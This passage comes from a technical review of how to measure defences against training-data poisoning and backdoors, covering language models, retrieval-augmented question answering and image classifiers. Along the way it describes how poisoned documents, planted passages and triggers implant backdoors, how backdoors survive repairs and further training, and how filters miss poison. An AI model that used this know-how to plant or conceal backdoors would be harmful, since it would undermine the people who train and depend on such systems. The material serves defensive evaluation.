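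The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant only while the rest of the training stays the same. In the 1,000-example dataset, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by a factor of 16. Later training on clean data also weakened the backdoors. About 100 examples of correct behaviour brought attack success below 30% in the GPT-3.5 Turbo models, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open model.

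So a number measured right after the poisoned stage may not apply to the finished system. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a different backdoor in a model that had gone through all its later training on clean data. With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each prompt. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents for a much stronger effect. The 1.4% result comes from a single training run, so the exact figure is uncertain.

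For an attack on a model's general attitudes, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples instead of their number. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poison that makes a model favour a chosen subject, such as a public figure or a religion, when someone asks for its favourites. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which contains twice as much poison but the same 40% share. Attack success also stayed far above that of a control model trained on clean data, even when the researchers gave the filter information about the attack.

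The two findings may not conflict. Clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response. A general preference has no trigger separating it from everything else the model learns, so clean examples may counteract it directly. The experiments also cover very different ranges, since a share of 40% is thousands of times larger than the share in any of the 72 models trained from scratch. Draganov and colleagues compared only two dataset sizes, which is weak support for a general rule.

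The damage from indiscriminate poisoning also seems to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained each poisoned language model alongside a clean one with the same architecture, amount of text and training schedule. They measured the damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it approximately followed a power law:

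damage = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

The values of C and a changed with the model's size and the stage of training. The exponent a matters for filtering because it determines how much the damage falls when a filter reduces ε. Halder and colleagues proved that a should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate around a well-defined optimum, but in their language models a was not a whole number. To explain this, they solved a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In that problem, the exponent depends on how common extreme examples are and how much data there is. In one case, it is 1 with ample data and 1/2 when the number of examples is limited relative to the number of dimensions.

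A filter that removes little clean data multiplies the poison rate by about (1 − recall). If damage is proportional to the poison rate raised to the power a, the filter multiplies the damage by about (1 − recall)^a. With 90% recall, 1% of the damage remains if a is 2, 10% if a is 1, and 32% if a is 1/2. If a is 1/2, even 99% recall leaves 10% of the damage.

### How much recall is enough

Suppose an attack needs at least k poisoned examples to work. The filter then has to leave fewer than k, which means

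recall > 1 − k / (N × ε)

If the attack instead needs a poison rate of at least s, and the filter loses little clean data, the condition is approximately

recall > 1 − s / ε

The table uses k = 50, the lower end of the fine-tuning range for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and an illustrative s of 0.05%.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Recall needed if 50 examples are enough | Recall needed if a 0.05% share is enough |
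|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 95% | about 95% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1% | 99.95% | about 95% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.01% | 95% | none |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples left after filtering, a larger dataset with the same poison rate needs a filter that removes a larger fraction of them. If it depends on their share of the dataset, the same filter is enough. When the number of poisoned examples is fixed, a larger dataset needs the same filter under the first rule and may need none under the second. An evaluation on 100,000 examples would give the same answer under both rules, so a defender could not use it to work out which one applies to a dataset of 10 million.

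Hu and colleagues conclude from the near-constant numbers that filters need "near-perfect recall". That is right when the attacker can plant many more documents than the attack requires. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack and 100 are not, a filter must remove 99% of 10,000 poisoned documents to get down to 100, but only 60% of 250. Defenders rarely know how many documents were planted, and an attacker who expects a filter has a reason to plant extra.

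Removing so few poisoned documents can also mean discarding many clean ones. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents are about as long, the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model come to roughly 155 million documents. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would discard about 155,000 clean documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones.

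### Stopping an attack without finding all the poison

Some defences miss much of the poison and still stop the attack, as EPIC did in the SAGE experiment. The clearest example is target-driven removal, which Hammoudeh and Lowd built on their estimates of how much each training example contributes to a prediction. An ordinary filter scores training examples by how unusual they look. Target-driven removal scores them by how strongly they pushed the model towards one suspicious prediction:

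1. For each test input that the defender is worried about, estimate the influence of every training example on the model's prediction.
2. Pick out the input whose prediction depends on an abnormal number of highly influential examples, and treat it as the attacker's likely target.
3. Remove the training examples whose influence on that prediction exceeds a cut-off, and retrain.
4. If the model still gives the attacker's label, estimate the influences again and repeat.

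They tested the removal steps on four attacks, with these average results:

| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after, on the chosen target | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in spoken digits | 99.8% | 0% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Backdoor in images | 90.5% | 0% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Targeted poisoning of film reviews | 97.9% | 0% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
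| Targeted poisoning of images | 77.9% | 0% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

In the last attack, the method left about 17 of the 50 poisoned images in the training set and removed about five of the 24,950 clean ones. A variant of the influence estimate removed less of the poison, 58.6%, with the same outcome. For comparison, Hammoudeh and Lowd cite a published result in which Deep k-NN removed 4.3% of the clean data in defending against this attack.

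The missed images could stay because the method removes examples in order of their estimated influence on the target, so the ones it leaves contributed least. Recall gives every poisoned example the same weight, regardless of how much it contributed.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that attack success on the target is zero by construction, because the procedure stops only when the target no longer receives the attacker's label. The columns for clean data and accuracy are more informative because those results could have been bad.

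A fairer test is whether removing the poison behind one target also protects the others. The researchers measured this for the two backdoors, where any input carrying the trigger is a target. Attack success across all targets fell from 100% to 4.7% for spoken digits and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images. With the variant estimate, the rates were 6.5% and 6.7%. Both attacks were much weaker but not eliminated, and the image result meets a 10% cut-off only with the variant estimate.

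These experiments also started from a real target, chosen at random, so they skipped the second step, identifying targets. The researchers tested that step separately, and it identified targets almost perfectly for three of the attacks and less reliably for the targeted poisoning of images. If a defender starts from an ordinary mistake instead of a real target, the procedure could keep deleting legitimate data until the prediction changes. An attacker could also try to provoke such deletions. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit on removals, beyond which a person would investigate.

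## How to measure the effect that remains

The measured residual effect can be near zero for reasons unrelated to the defence. The scoring rule may miss successful attacks, or the evaluator may have picked targets that are hard to poison. A small number of tests can also miss an attack that only works occasionally.

### What counts as a success

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested defences for systems in which a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection. The attacker plants a passage that supports a wrong answer to a chosen question. The researchers ran the four-condition comparison separately for each question, saving all four answers and keeping the attacker's answer and the model the same. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, where a correct answer usually needs facts from more than one passage, and 100 from Natural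 Questions, a set of real search queries. The model read the five highest-ranked passages.

Comparing answers question by question, with and without a defence, shows changes that can cancel out in the total. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question and no defence, 60 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's answer. TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then has the model reconcile the rest with what it already knows, also ended at 60. It prevented 20 of the attacker's answers but introduced 20 on other questions. KeywordAgg, which answers from each passage separately and combines the results, prevented 15 and introduced 15. An instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence prevented 7 and introduced 19, raising the total to 72. Dahal and Xiong adapted these defences to a common setup, so the original systems might score differently.

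The residual effect also depends on which clean control is used. Without poison, TrustRAG raised the number of answers containing the attacker's answer from 17 to 29. Measured against the undefended control, the residual effect is 60 − 17 = 43 points, the same as the attack achieved without a defence. Measured against the defended control, it is 60 − 29 = 31 points, so TrustRAG appears to have removed 12 points of the attack's effect, but the whole reduction comes from the defence making the clean system worse.

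These counts use string matching, which marks an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the model's answer, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 HotpotQA questions on which TrustRAG had changed the string-match result. In 20 of them, the attack was marked successful only without TrustRAG, and 16 of these preventions were genuine. In the other 20, it was marked successful only with TrustRAG, but just 6 of these successes were genuine. In the remaining 14, the model had mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

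They then gave the same saved answers to a second language model, which judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. The table gives the number of successes in 100 questions with one planted passage.

| Defence | HotpotQA, string match | HotpotQA, endorsed | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
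| Caution instruction | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG had no net effect on attack success measured by string match, but removed more than two thirds of the successes measured by endorsement. On Natural Questions, the ranking of TrustRAG and KeywordAgg reverses depending on which measure is used. The difference in endorsement there is probably real, since on the 77 questions where the judge gave a definite verdict for both defences, TrustRAG's endorsement rate was 14.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 24.3).

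The judge also makes mistakes. In a blind check of 100 answers, people agreed with 64 of its 69 definite verdicts on endorsement, but it returned "uncertain" on another 26. It was also uncertain about 10 of TrustRAG's 100 answers on HotpotQA with one planted passage, so the count of 11 endorsements could be as high as 21. For most of TrustRAG's answers to clean questions (147 of 200 on HotpotQA), the judge could not determine whether the answer was correct, so it is unclear how much the defence reduces usefulness.

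A recording error can distort the count more than either scoring rule. An early version of the test software saved only the first line of each KeywordAgg response, so KeywordAgg's count on HotpotQA came out at 23 instead of 60, and at 26 instead of 91 with five planted passages per question. Dahal and Xiong recovered the full responses and corrected the counts.

The chance of wrongly scoring an attack as successful also grows with the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, gives a formula for this. If a judge wrongly marks a fraction f of failed attempts as successes, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f at 1% and 90 attempts per request, an evaluator would report a successful attack on about 60% of requests even if the model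 never complied.

### What a zero consists of

Endorsement scoring still counts a refusal as a failed attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, the thesis that recommends reporting refusals, bases that advice on figures from a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. An attack succeeded only if the answer left out the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal. One defence, a source filter, lowers the ranking of passages that do not come from a list of official documents. Another checks each sentence of the answer against the passages it cites and withholds the answer if it cannot confirm them. A third defence had no measurable effect. The system answered 72 poisoned questions and 78 clean ones, three times each.

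| Defence | Attack success | Refusals on poisoned questions | Correct on poisoned questions | Correct on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Only the combination reduced attack success to zero, which makes it the best of the four by that measure alone. But it answered fewer than half as many poisoned questions correctly as the undefended system. The source filter is far more useful, although it left five successful attacks in 216 answers.

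Neither defence recognised a false claim. The source filter removed the planted documents because they were not on its list of trusted sources, regardless of their content. The answer check withheld answers because it could not confirm them, and in the main experiment it never found a contradiction. So the result would not apply to a collection that has no such list, or to users who need an answer.

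Counting the planted passages that got through would have missed the five successful attacks, since none of those answers cited one. The system also builds a graph of entities and relations from its documents, and the defences did not inspect the graph's text descriptions. When the thesis author captured the model's full input for two similar cases from a later run, the poisoned claim was in those descriptions every time. Some of the poison still reached the model even though filter recall, measured on passages, was 100%.

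The strict scoring rule also missed one type of attack. In three test cases, the attacker planted a fake notice saying that a 2026 amendment had changed a required measurement. All 18 answers repeated the false value as the current requirement, so a builder following them would have used the wrong measurement. The rule counted none of these answers as successful attacks, because they also gave the true value and described it as superseded. It marked many of them correct.

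### Which attacks and which targets

A result applies only to the attack tested, even if the scoring rule is sound. Dahal and Xiong also tried detectors that use the relevance scores of the retrieved passages and make the system abstain when the pattern is unusual. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, a detector based on the gap between scores caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks. With five, it caught none of 96, probably because all five passages the model read were then poisoned, leaving no genuine passage for comparison. With a different language model, the detector caught 78 of 80 successful attacks with one planted passage and none of 100 with five.

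The choice of target can mislead in a similar way. Researchers usually pick the targets of a targeted attack at random and report the average success rate, which can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran gradient matching, the targeted attack from the SAGE experiment, on 100 aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10. They tried to make the model classify each photograph as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attempt and 1% poison. Average success was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the 900 photograph and class pairs succeeded in every run, and 17.4% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

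To predict which targets are easy, they look at how a model learns the image when there is no poison at all. They train M models from different random starts and record each model's prediction for the image after each of N passes through the data. The measure, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy, is

EPA = (number of correct predictions of the image) / (M × N)

For CIFAR-10, M was 100 and N was 40, so each image's score is based on 4,000 predictions. An image that the models classify correctly from early in training onward has an EPA near 1. An image whose predicted label keeps changing probably lies near a boundary between classes, so a little poison can push it across. When the true label is unknown, a related score uses the share of predictions that match the most common one.

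Xu, Zhang and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, and ran 72,000 attacks. For aeroplanes, average success was 47.3% on the high-EPA images and 93.8% on the low-EPA ones. The gap depended on the amount of poison. For dogs, at 1% poison, the attack succeeded in 96% of attempts on high-EPA images and 99% on low-EPA ones. At 0.1% poison, it succeeded in 26% of attempts on high-EPA images and 66% on low-EPA ones.

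EPA does not depend on which wrong label the attacker wants, so they added two measures that do. The poisoning distance is the smallest single step in the model's weights that would change the prediction to the attacker's label:

distance = min { η > 0 : f(x; w − ηg) = t }

Here w stands for the weights of the clean model, t for the attacker's label, and g for the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights makes t less likely. Stepping against g makes t more likely, and η is the size of the step. The other measure applies an earlier theorem to the weights reached by that step, which gives a lower limit on the share of poison needed to reach them. Neither measure requires running an attack, and both separated easy from hard cases among images with similar EPA.

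In a random sample of 200 aeroplane photographs, EPA had a correlation of only −0.14 with the success of gradient matching, so it picks out the extremes much better than it ranks ordinary images. It failed on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. In one test there, the attack succeeded on 66% of high-EPA attempts and 25% of low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected order. Xu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models not having learned the dataset well enough for their training history to be informative.

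They recommend that researchers who evaluate an attack report its success on the hardest targets, and that defenders protect the most vulnerable ones first. A claim of full mitigation should be tested on the vulnerable targets, because hard targets often survive without any defence and testing on them reveals little about the filter. An average residual effect of 5% can mean that every target has a 5% chance of being misclassified, or that the attack always works on one target in twenty. In the second case, an attacker who is free to choose would pick one of the vulnerable targets, and a test on 20 random targets would miss all of them 36% of the time. An attacker with a fixed aim, such as a rival's bid, can't choose, so the average over plausible targets should be reported as well.

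The control matters more when the targets are vulnerable. Clean models usually misclassify an image with a very low EPA, and sometimes they give it the label the attacker wants. Xu, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations from part of their analysis for this reason. An evaluator should compare the result for each target with the control's prediction for that target, not with an average over all targets.

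### How many tests a zero needs

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of p and the evaluator runs n independent tests. Each test fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this limit, a result of zero in n trials would occur less than one time in twenty. For large n, the limit is about 3/n.

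| Tests, all without a success | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

So a claim that the rate is below 1% needs at least 299 tests without a success. If the evaluator tolerates a residual effect of up to 5 points, 59 such tests are enough, and a tolerance of 2 points needs 149. Experiments that repeat a whole attack rarely include that many tests. SAGE's 5% was one success in 20 datasets, for which the same method gives an upper limit of about 22%.

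A clean result is weaker evidence when the event being tested for is rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set of harmful requests. Such a result favours a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

A published 0% may not mean zero successes, since two successes in 500 tests also round to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a percentage without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish an exact count.

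The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but in poisoning experiments they often aren't. In Dahal and Xiong's experiment, the questions came in groups of ten that shared planted passages. If all the questions in a group succeeded or failed together, 100 questions would give only as much information as ten, and the upper limit after no successes would be 26% instead of 3%. The true figure lies between the two. Dahal and Xiong accounted for this by resampling whole groups when they calculated their intervals. The building-regulations result of zero in 216 answers has the same problem, because it comes from three attempts at each of 72 questions. The upper limit is 1.4% if the attempts are independent and 4.1% if all three attempts at a question always agree.

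### Test inputs and training runs

For a backdoor, an evaluator can put the trigger on thousands of test images at almost no cost. That measures one trained model very precisely, but a defence claim is about what happens whenever someone applies the defence and trains a model. Another run with a different random seed may give a different rate. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two sources of variation. If each run has its own fresh test sample, then

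variance of the average over R runs = (variance between runs + variance from the choice of test inputs) / R

Adding test inputs reduces only the variance from the choice of inputs, and reducing the rest requires more training runs. If every run uses the same test set, as is usual, the conclusion applies to that test set, and the formula doesn't measure how a different test set would have changed it.

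The variation between runs is often much larger than the variation from the choice of test examples. In the voice-command study, the standard deviation of attack success across the ten filterings was 5.8 points, and the choice of the 408 test recordings could account for at most 2.5 points.

Variation between runs also depends on how much poison is left. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained small add-ons for a language model that sort prompts into malicious and harmless, with a backdoor that made the model pass malicious prompts. Single runs gave 1.7% attack success with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. In between, three runs at each count gave these results:

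| Poisoned examples | Average attack success | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |

By contrast, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) found that the success rates of three image backdoors at a 5% poison rate varied by less than half a point across seeds. An undefended attack usually has far more poison than it needs, so its success rate is stable. A filter that removes most of the poison can leave an amount close to the minimum the attack needs, so that success depends on chance. An evaluator who sees stable results without the defence and therefore runs the defended case only once could get any result in the range that defended runs produce.

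Averages over runs can also hide individual models on which more of the attack remains. In their experiments with never-poisoned twins, Xu and colleagues applied nine defences to 14 separately trained CIFAR-10 models. Five defences reduced average attack success to 5% or less, but only four of those got it below 5% on every model.

### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

Researchers often compare a defended model with a control, find no statistically significant difference, and conclude that the two are equal. Suppose the attack succeeds in 3 of 20 trials against the defended model and in none of 20 against the control. The difference is not significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts (p = 0.23). But the observed gap is 15 percentage points, and the upper confidence limit on the defended model's true rate is 34%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*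 (2026) notes in a different setting that nothing is detectable if the evaluation is small enough. Treating a non-significant difference as equality therefore makes it easier to conclude that a defence works when fewer tests are run.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The starting assumption is that the defended model and the control differ by at least the tolerance δ, and the data have to rule this out. With Δ for the true difference in average attack success, the usual procedure is:

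1. Choose δ before running the experiment.
2. Test whether the data rule out Δ ≤ −δ, at the 5% level.
3. Test whether the data rule out Δ ≥ δ, at the 5% level.
4. Claim equivalence only if they rule out both.

This gives the same verdict as calculating a 90% confidence interval for Δ and checking that all of it lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. When training runs are the unit, the interval is

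(difference in averages) ± t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across the runs of each kind, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and t comes from the standard table for that many runs.

Knopov and Shvai became interested in this after an earlier study by Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each. The methods' AUROC scores were within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not confirm equivalence within 0.01. They later calculated that with two runs per method, the test had about a 3% chance of confirming equivalence. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

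Poisoning defences can need more runs. If the standard deviation is the voice-command figure of 5.8 points, the control doesn't vary and the observed difference is exactly zero, the interval fits within a tolerance of 5 points after 6 defended runs, but within 2 points only after 25. Any difference between the observed averages raises these numbers. The method also assumes that the averages roughly follow a bell curve. This may not hold after a good defence, because most runs may give zero attack success and a few may give a high rate. Listing the result of every run lets readers see whether that has happened.

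### Effects that the test does not trigger

Everything so far measures attack success with the trigger the evaluator planted. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that most defence papers do the same, and so assume that stopping the known trigger removes the backdoor. It found that other input patterns could still activate a backdoor after a defence had suppressed the original trigger. Lelle's backdoors also responded to inputs that the training data never contained. A model trained with one reference to a numbered internet standard as its trigger passed 96% of malicious prompts that carried any reference to that series, but only 17% of those that cited other kinds of standard in the same format. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on probes such as phrases unrelated to it. When Lelle used a set of these phrases to look for backdoored models, they missed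 between 13% and 17% of the models.

Planting a known backdoor and removing it does not reliably show that an unknown one is gone. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) argues that backdoors with the same purpose may share internal mechanisms, so training out the planted one could also disable the unknown one. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried a version of this on a document search model. The planted backdoor went from 100% to 0%, but the original one survived, so a defender who judged success by the planted backdoor would have wrongly reported a complete removal. The defence came from image classification, and a version built for search might do better.

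A backdoor can also return when someone trains the model further. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested image models that several repair methods had brought to very low attack success. After five more training passes on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger, attack success recovered quickly for every method. For two of the best, it rose by about 82 and 85 points on average. After the same training, attack success stayed low in models that had never been poisoned and in models repaired by someone who knew the exact trigger, which suggests that the ordinary repairs had hidden the backdoor without removing it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found the same pattern in models that handle both images and text, where 50 poisoned samples were enough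 to bring back high attack success after two standard repairs.

A relearning test needs a control because any model will learn a backdoor from enough poison. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) repaired poisoned language-model add-ons until attack success was 0%, then retrained them on five poisoned examples. After one pass, attack success was back at 92–100% for most of the standard repairs, while a clean base model was still at 0%. After the second pass, the clean model also reached 100%, so the test could no longer distinguish a hidden backdoor from no backdoor. The quantity to report is therefore how much faster the repaired model relearns the attack than the control does.

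Some repairs are harder to undo. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports one that came close to an ideal removal when the researchers tried to restore the backdoor. It also reports that Min and colleagues' improved repair resisted several conventional attacks, with some loss of clean accuracy.

Ordinary further training, without new poison, does not reliably remove a backdoor's remaining effect. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that simple backdoors fade as users adapt a language model to new tasks, but one designed to last kept more than 99% of its effect. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), reinforcement learning made a poisoned software agent better at its normal work but left the backdoor in place.

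These experiments mostly concern repairs to a model that has already learned the backdoor. Data sanitisation has an advantage because the defender trains a new model on the filtered data, and that model does not start with the original backdoor in its weights. The advantage is complete only if the filter removes all the poison. If it leaves ten examples where an attack needs twenty, the model may show no attack success and still need less new poison than a clean model to learn the backdoor. This matters mainly for a model that will keep learning from data the attacker can reach. The evaluator can test for it by training the defended model and the control on the same small amount of poison and comparing how much of the backdoor each one learns.

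## How attack success changes with the strength of the filter

Most defences can be made gentler or more aggressive, and defence strength is how aggressive the defender makes them. Changing it can move the measured attack success from near 100% to near zero, so a residual effect applies only to the strength at which it was measured.

The strength of a filter that discards a fixed share of the data is the fraction it removes, p. Other defences have different settings, and for some a lower value means a stronger defence.

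| Defence | Setting | Stronger when the setting is | Cost of a stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the most suspicious examples | fraction removed, p | higher | clean examples |
| Discard examples far from their class average | distance threshold | lower | unusual clean examples |
| Discard examples packed unusually close together | distance threshold | higher | clean examples in dense regions |
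| Add random noise during training | amount of noise | higher | accuracy on all inputs |
| Penalise large weights (regularisation) | weight of the penalty, λ | higher | a worse fit to the clean data |

The last two defences leave the data alone. With noisy training, the trainer limits how much each example can contribute to an update and then adds random noise, so a small group of examples can't steer the model far. Regularisation changes the quantity that training minimises:

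average training loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

A larger λ keeps the weights small, which limits the pull of any group of examples, including the clean ones.

### One attack, two results

Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of 50,000 training images, and two research groups test the same filter against the attack. The invented figures below show the filter's effect at each strength. A control model trained only on clean images gives the attacker's label 1% of the time.

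| Fraction removed | Poison caught | Poison left | False positive rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0% | 95% | 95.0% |
| 0.5% | 175 | 325 | 0.2% | 85% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 300 | 200 | 0.4% | 60% | 94.9% |
| 2% | 410 | 90 | 1.2% | 25% | 94.6% |
| 5% | 480 | 20 | 4.1% | 5% | 93.7% |
| 20% | 498 | 2 | 19.2% | 1% | 89.0% |

Two groups can test the same attack against the same filter and get different results, even though both report accurate measurements. One group sets the filter to remove 1% of the data, because 1% of the data is poisoned. It reports 60% attack success and concludes that the attack beats the filter. The other group removes 5% of the data, to be safe, and reports that the filter cuts attack success to 5%.

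The claim that an attack beats a filter is incomplete, because it could mean that the attack succeeded at the one setting tested or that no acceptable setting stops it. For example, Koh and colleagues broke filters set to remove 5% of the data, but that result doesn't show how the same attacks would do against a filter that removes 20%.

Using the earlier tolerances, an attack beats a filter in the broader sense if no setting keeps both the residual effect within δ and the loss of clean accuracy within κ. With δ at 5 points and κ at 2, the 5% setting passes, because the residual effect is 4 points and the loss of accuracy is 1.3. With κ at 1 point, no setting in the table passes, because the 5% setting loses too much accuracy and the 2% setting leaves a residual effect of 24 points. Two readers could therefore agree on every number in the table but disagree about whether the filter works,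 because they differ on how much accuracy is worth giving up.

### The setting and what it achieves

A filter's actual strength is its recall and false positive rate at a given setting, such as "remove 5%" or "threshold 0.4". These rates depend on the data, so the setting is only a nominal measure of strength.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter for question answering over retrieved documents. Planted passages that give the same false answer tend to resemble one another. The filter therefore retrieves ten passages, groups similar ones, and deletes the most suspicious group of at least three, judged by how relevant, large and tightly packed it is. The adjustable setting is the distance threshold at which the filter stops merging passages into groups. If the threshold is too low, the planted passages never form a group, and if it is too high, genuine passages join theirs.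 The table shows the results with five planted passages per question on three standard question sets.

| Threshold | HotpotQA: recall / false positives | Natural Questions: recall / false positives | MS MARCO: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 18% / 7% |
| 0.5 | 67% / 2% | 64% / 0% | 63% / 11% |
| 0.6 | 89% / 12% | 85% / 8% | 83% / 24% |
| Set for each question | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 95% / 10% |

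At a threshold of 0.4, the filter caught three times as much of the poison on HotpotQA as on MS MARCO. If a paper gave only the threshold, readers could not tell how much of the poison its filter caught.

The last row sets the threshold by a rule instead of using a fixed number. For each question, the filter finds every passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts the distances, and places the threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them. If the threshold is above 0.702, the filter doesn't group the passages for that question, so it removes no group.

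The rule had better recall than any fixed threshold, but it can still delete too much. For the question of which Pennsylvania county contains the borough of Macungie, the rule set the threshold at 0.697. Nine of the ten passages, five planted and four genuine, formed one group, and the filter deleted them all. The one passage left was about renting apartments. The language model answered correctly anyway, so a score based on answers would not have shown the mistake.

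Jiao and colleagues also tested the rule with no poison, and it deleted 11.4% of the ordinary passages. When the genuine passages paraphrased one another, it deleted 35.6%, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%.

The fraction of the data removed, p, also has to be compared with the fraction poisoned, ε, because recall can't exceed p/ε. Removing 5% of the data could catch all of the poison if 1% is poisoned, but at most a quarter of it if 20% is. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TraceGuard* for models trained on pairs of images and text. Their filter ranks the pairs in several ways and sets how many to remove by finding where the rankings stop agreeing. When the BadCLIP++ attack poisoned 20% of the data, attack success was 97.6% with a version of the filter that always removed 5%, and 4.0% with the version that set the amount automatically.

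They also compared the two versions on five attacks, with one training run for each result.

| Attack | Success with no filter | Fixed 5% removal | Amount chosen from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 31.1% | 58.9% | 0.9% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | 68.3% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 91.4% | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| MP-Nav | 94.3% | 74.3% | 0.7% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

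The rise for Text-Guided Backdoor may be due to chance, since its success rate with no filter had a standard deviation of 12.5 points across three other runs.

The amount removed explains only part of the gap. The full filter also revises its choice of suspicious pairs, for example by looking for uncommon phrases that many of them share. On MP-Nav, these later steps raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%. Changing p while keeping the original ranking could not have done both. Against BadCLIP++, attack success was 4.2% with the filter and 88.8% when the same number of pairs was discarded at random. The fraction removed is a poor measure of strength when two filters rank the data differently.

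Using the data to choose how much to remove also has limits. The filter missed the poison at all four poison rates tested between zero and 5%. On unpoisoned data, it removed 5–10% of the data in single-source collections and 20% in a mixed collection.

### Loose filters, tight filters and the best point between them

Some filters defend a classifier against indiscriminate attacks by discarding examples far from their class average. A loose filter lets in the extreme examples that do the most damage. A tighter filter forces the attacker to use milder examples, but it also discards more of the unusual genuine examples that the classifier needs. The total damage is the sum of the two effects, so it usually falls and then rises as the filter tightens.

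The best strength depends on the poison rate. As an illustration, suppose that at removal fraction p the poison adds 100 × ε × e^(−10p) points to the test error, and the lost clean data adds 50 × p points. With 20% poison and no filter, the error rises by 20 points. The sum is smallest where the two effects balance at the margin:

1000 × ε × e^(−10p) = 50

p = 0.1 × ln(20 × ε)

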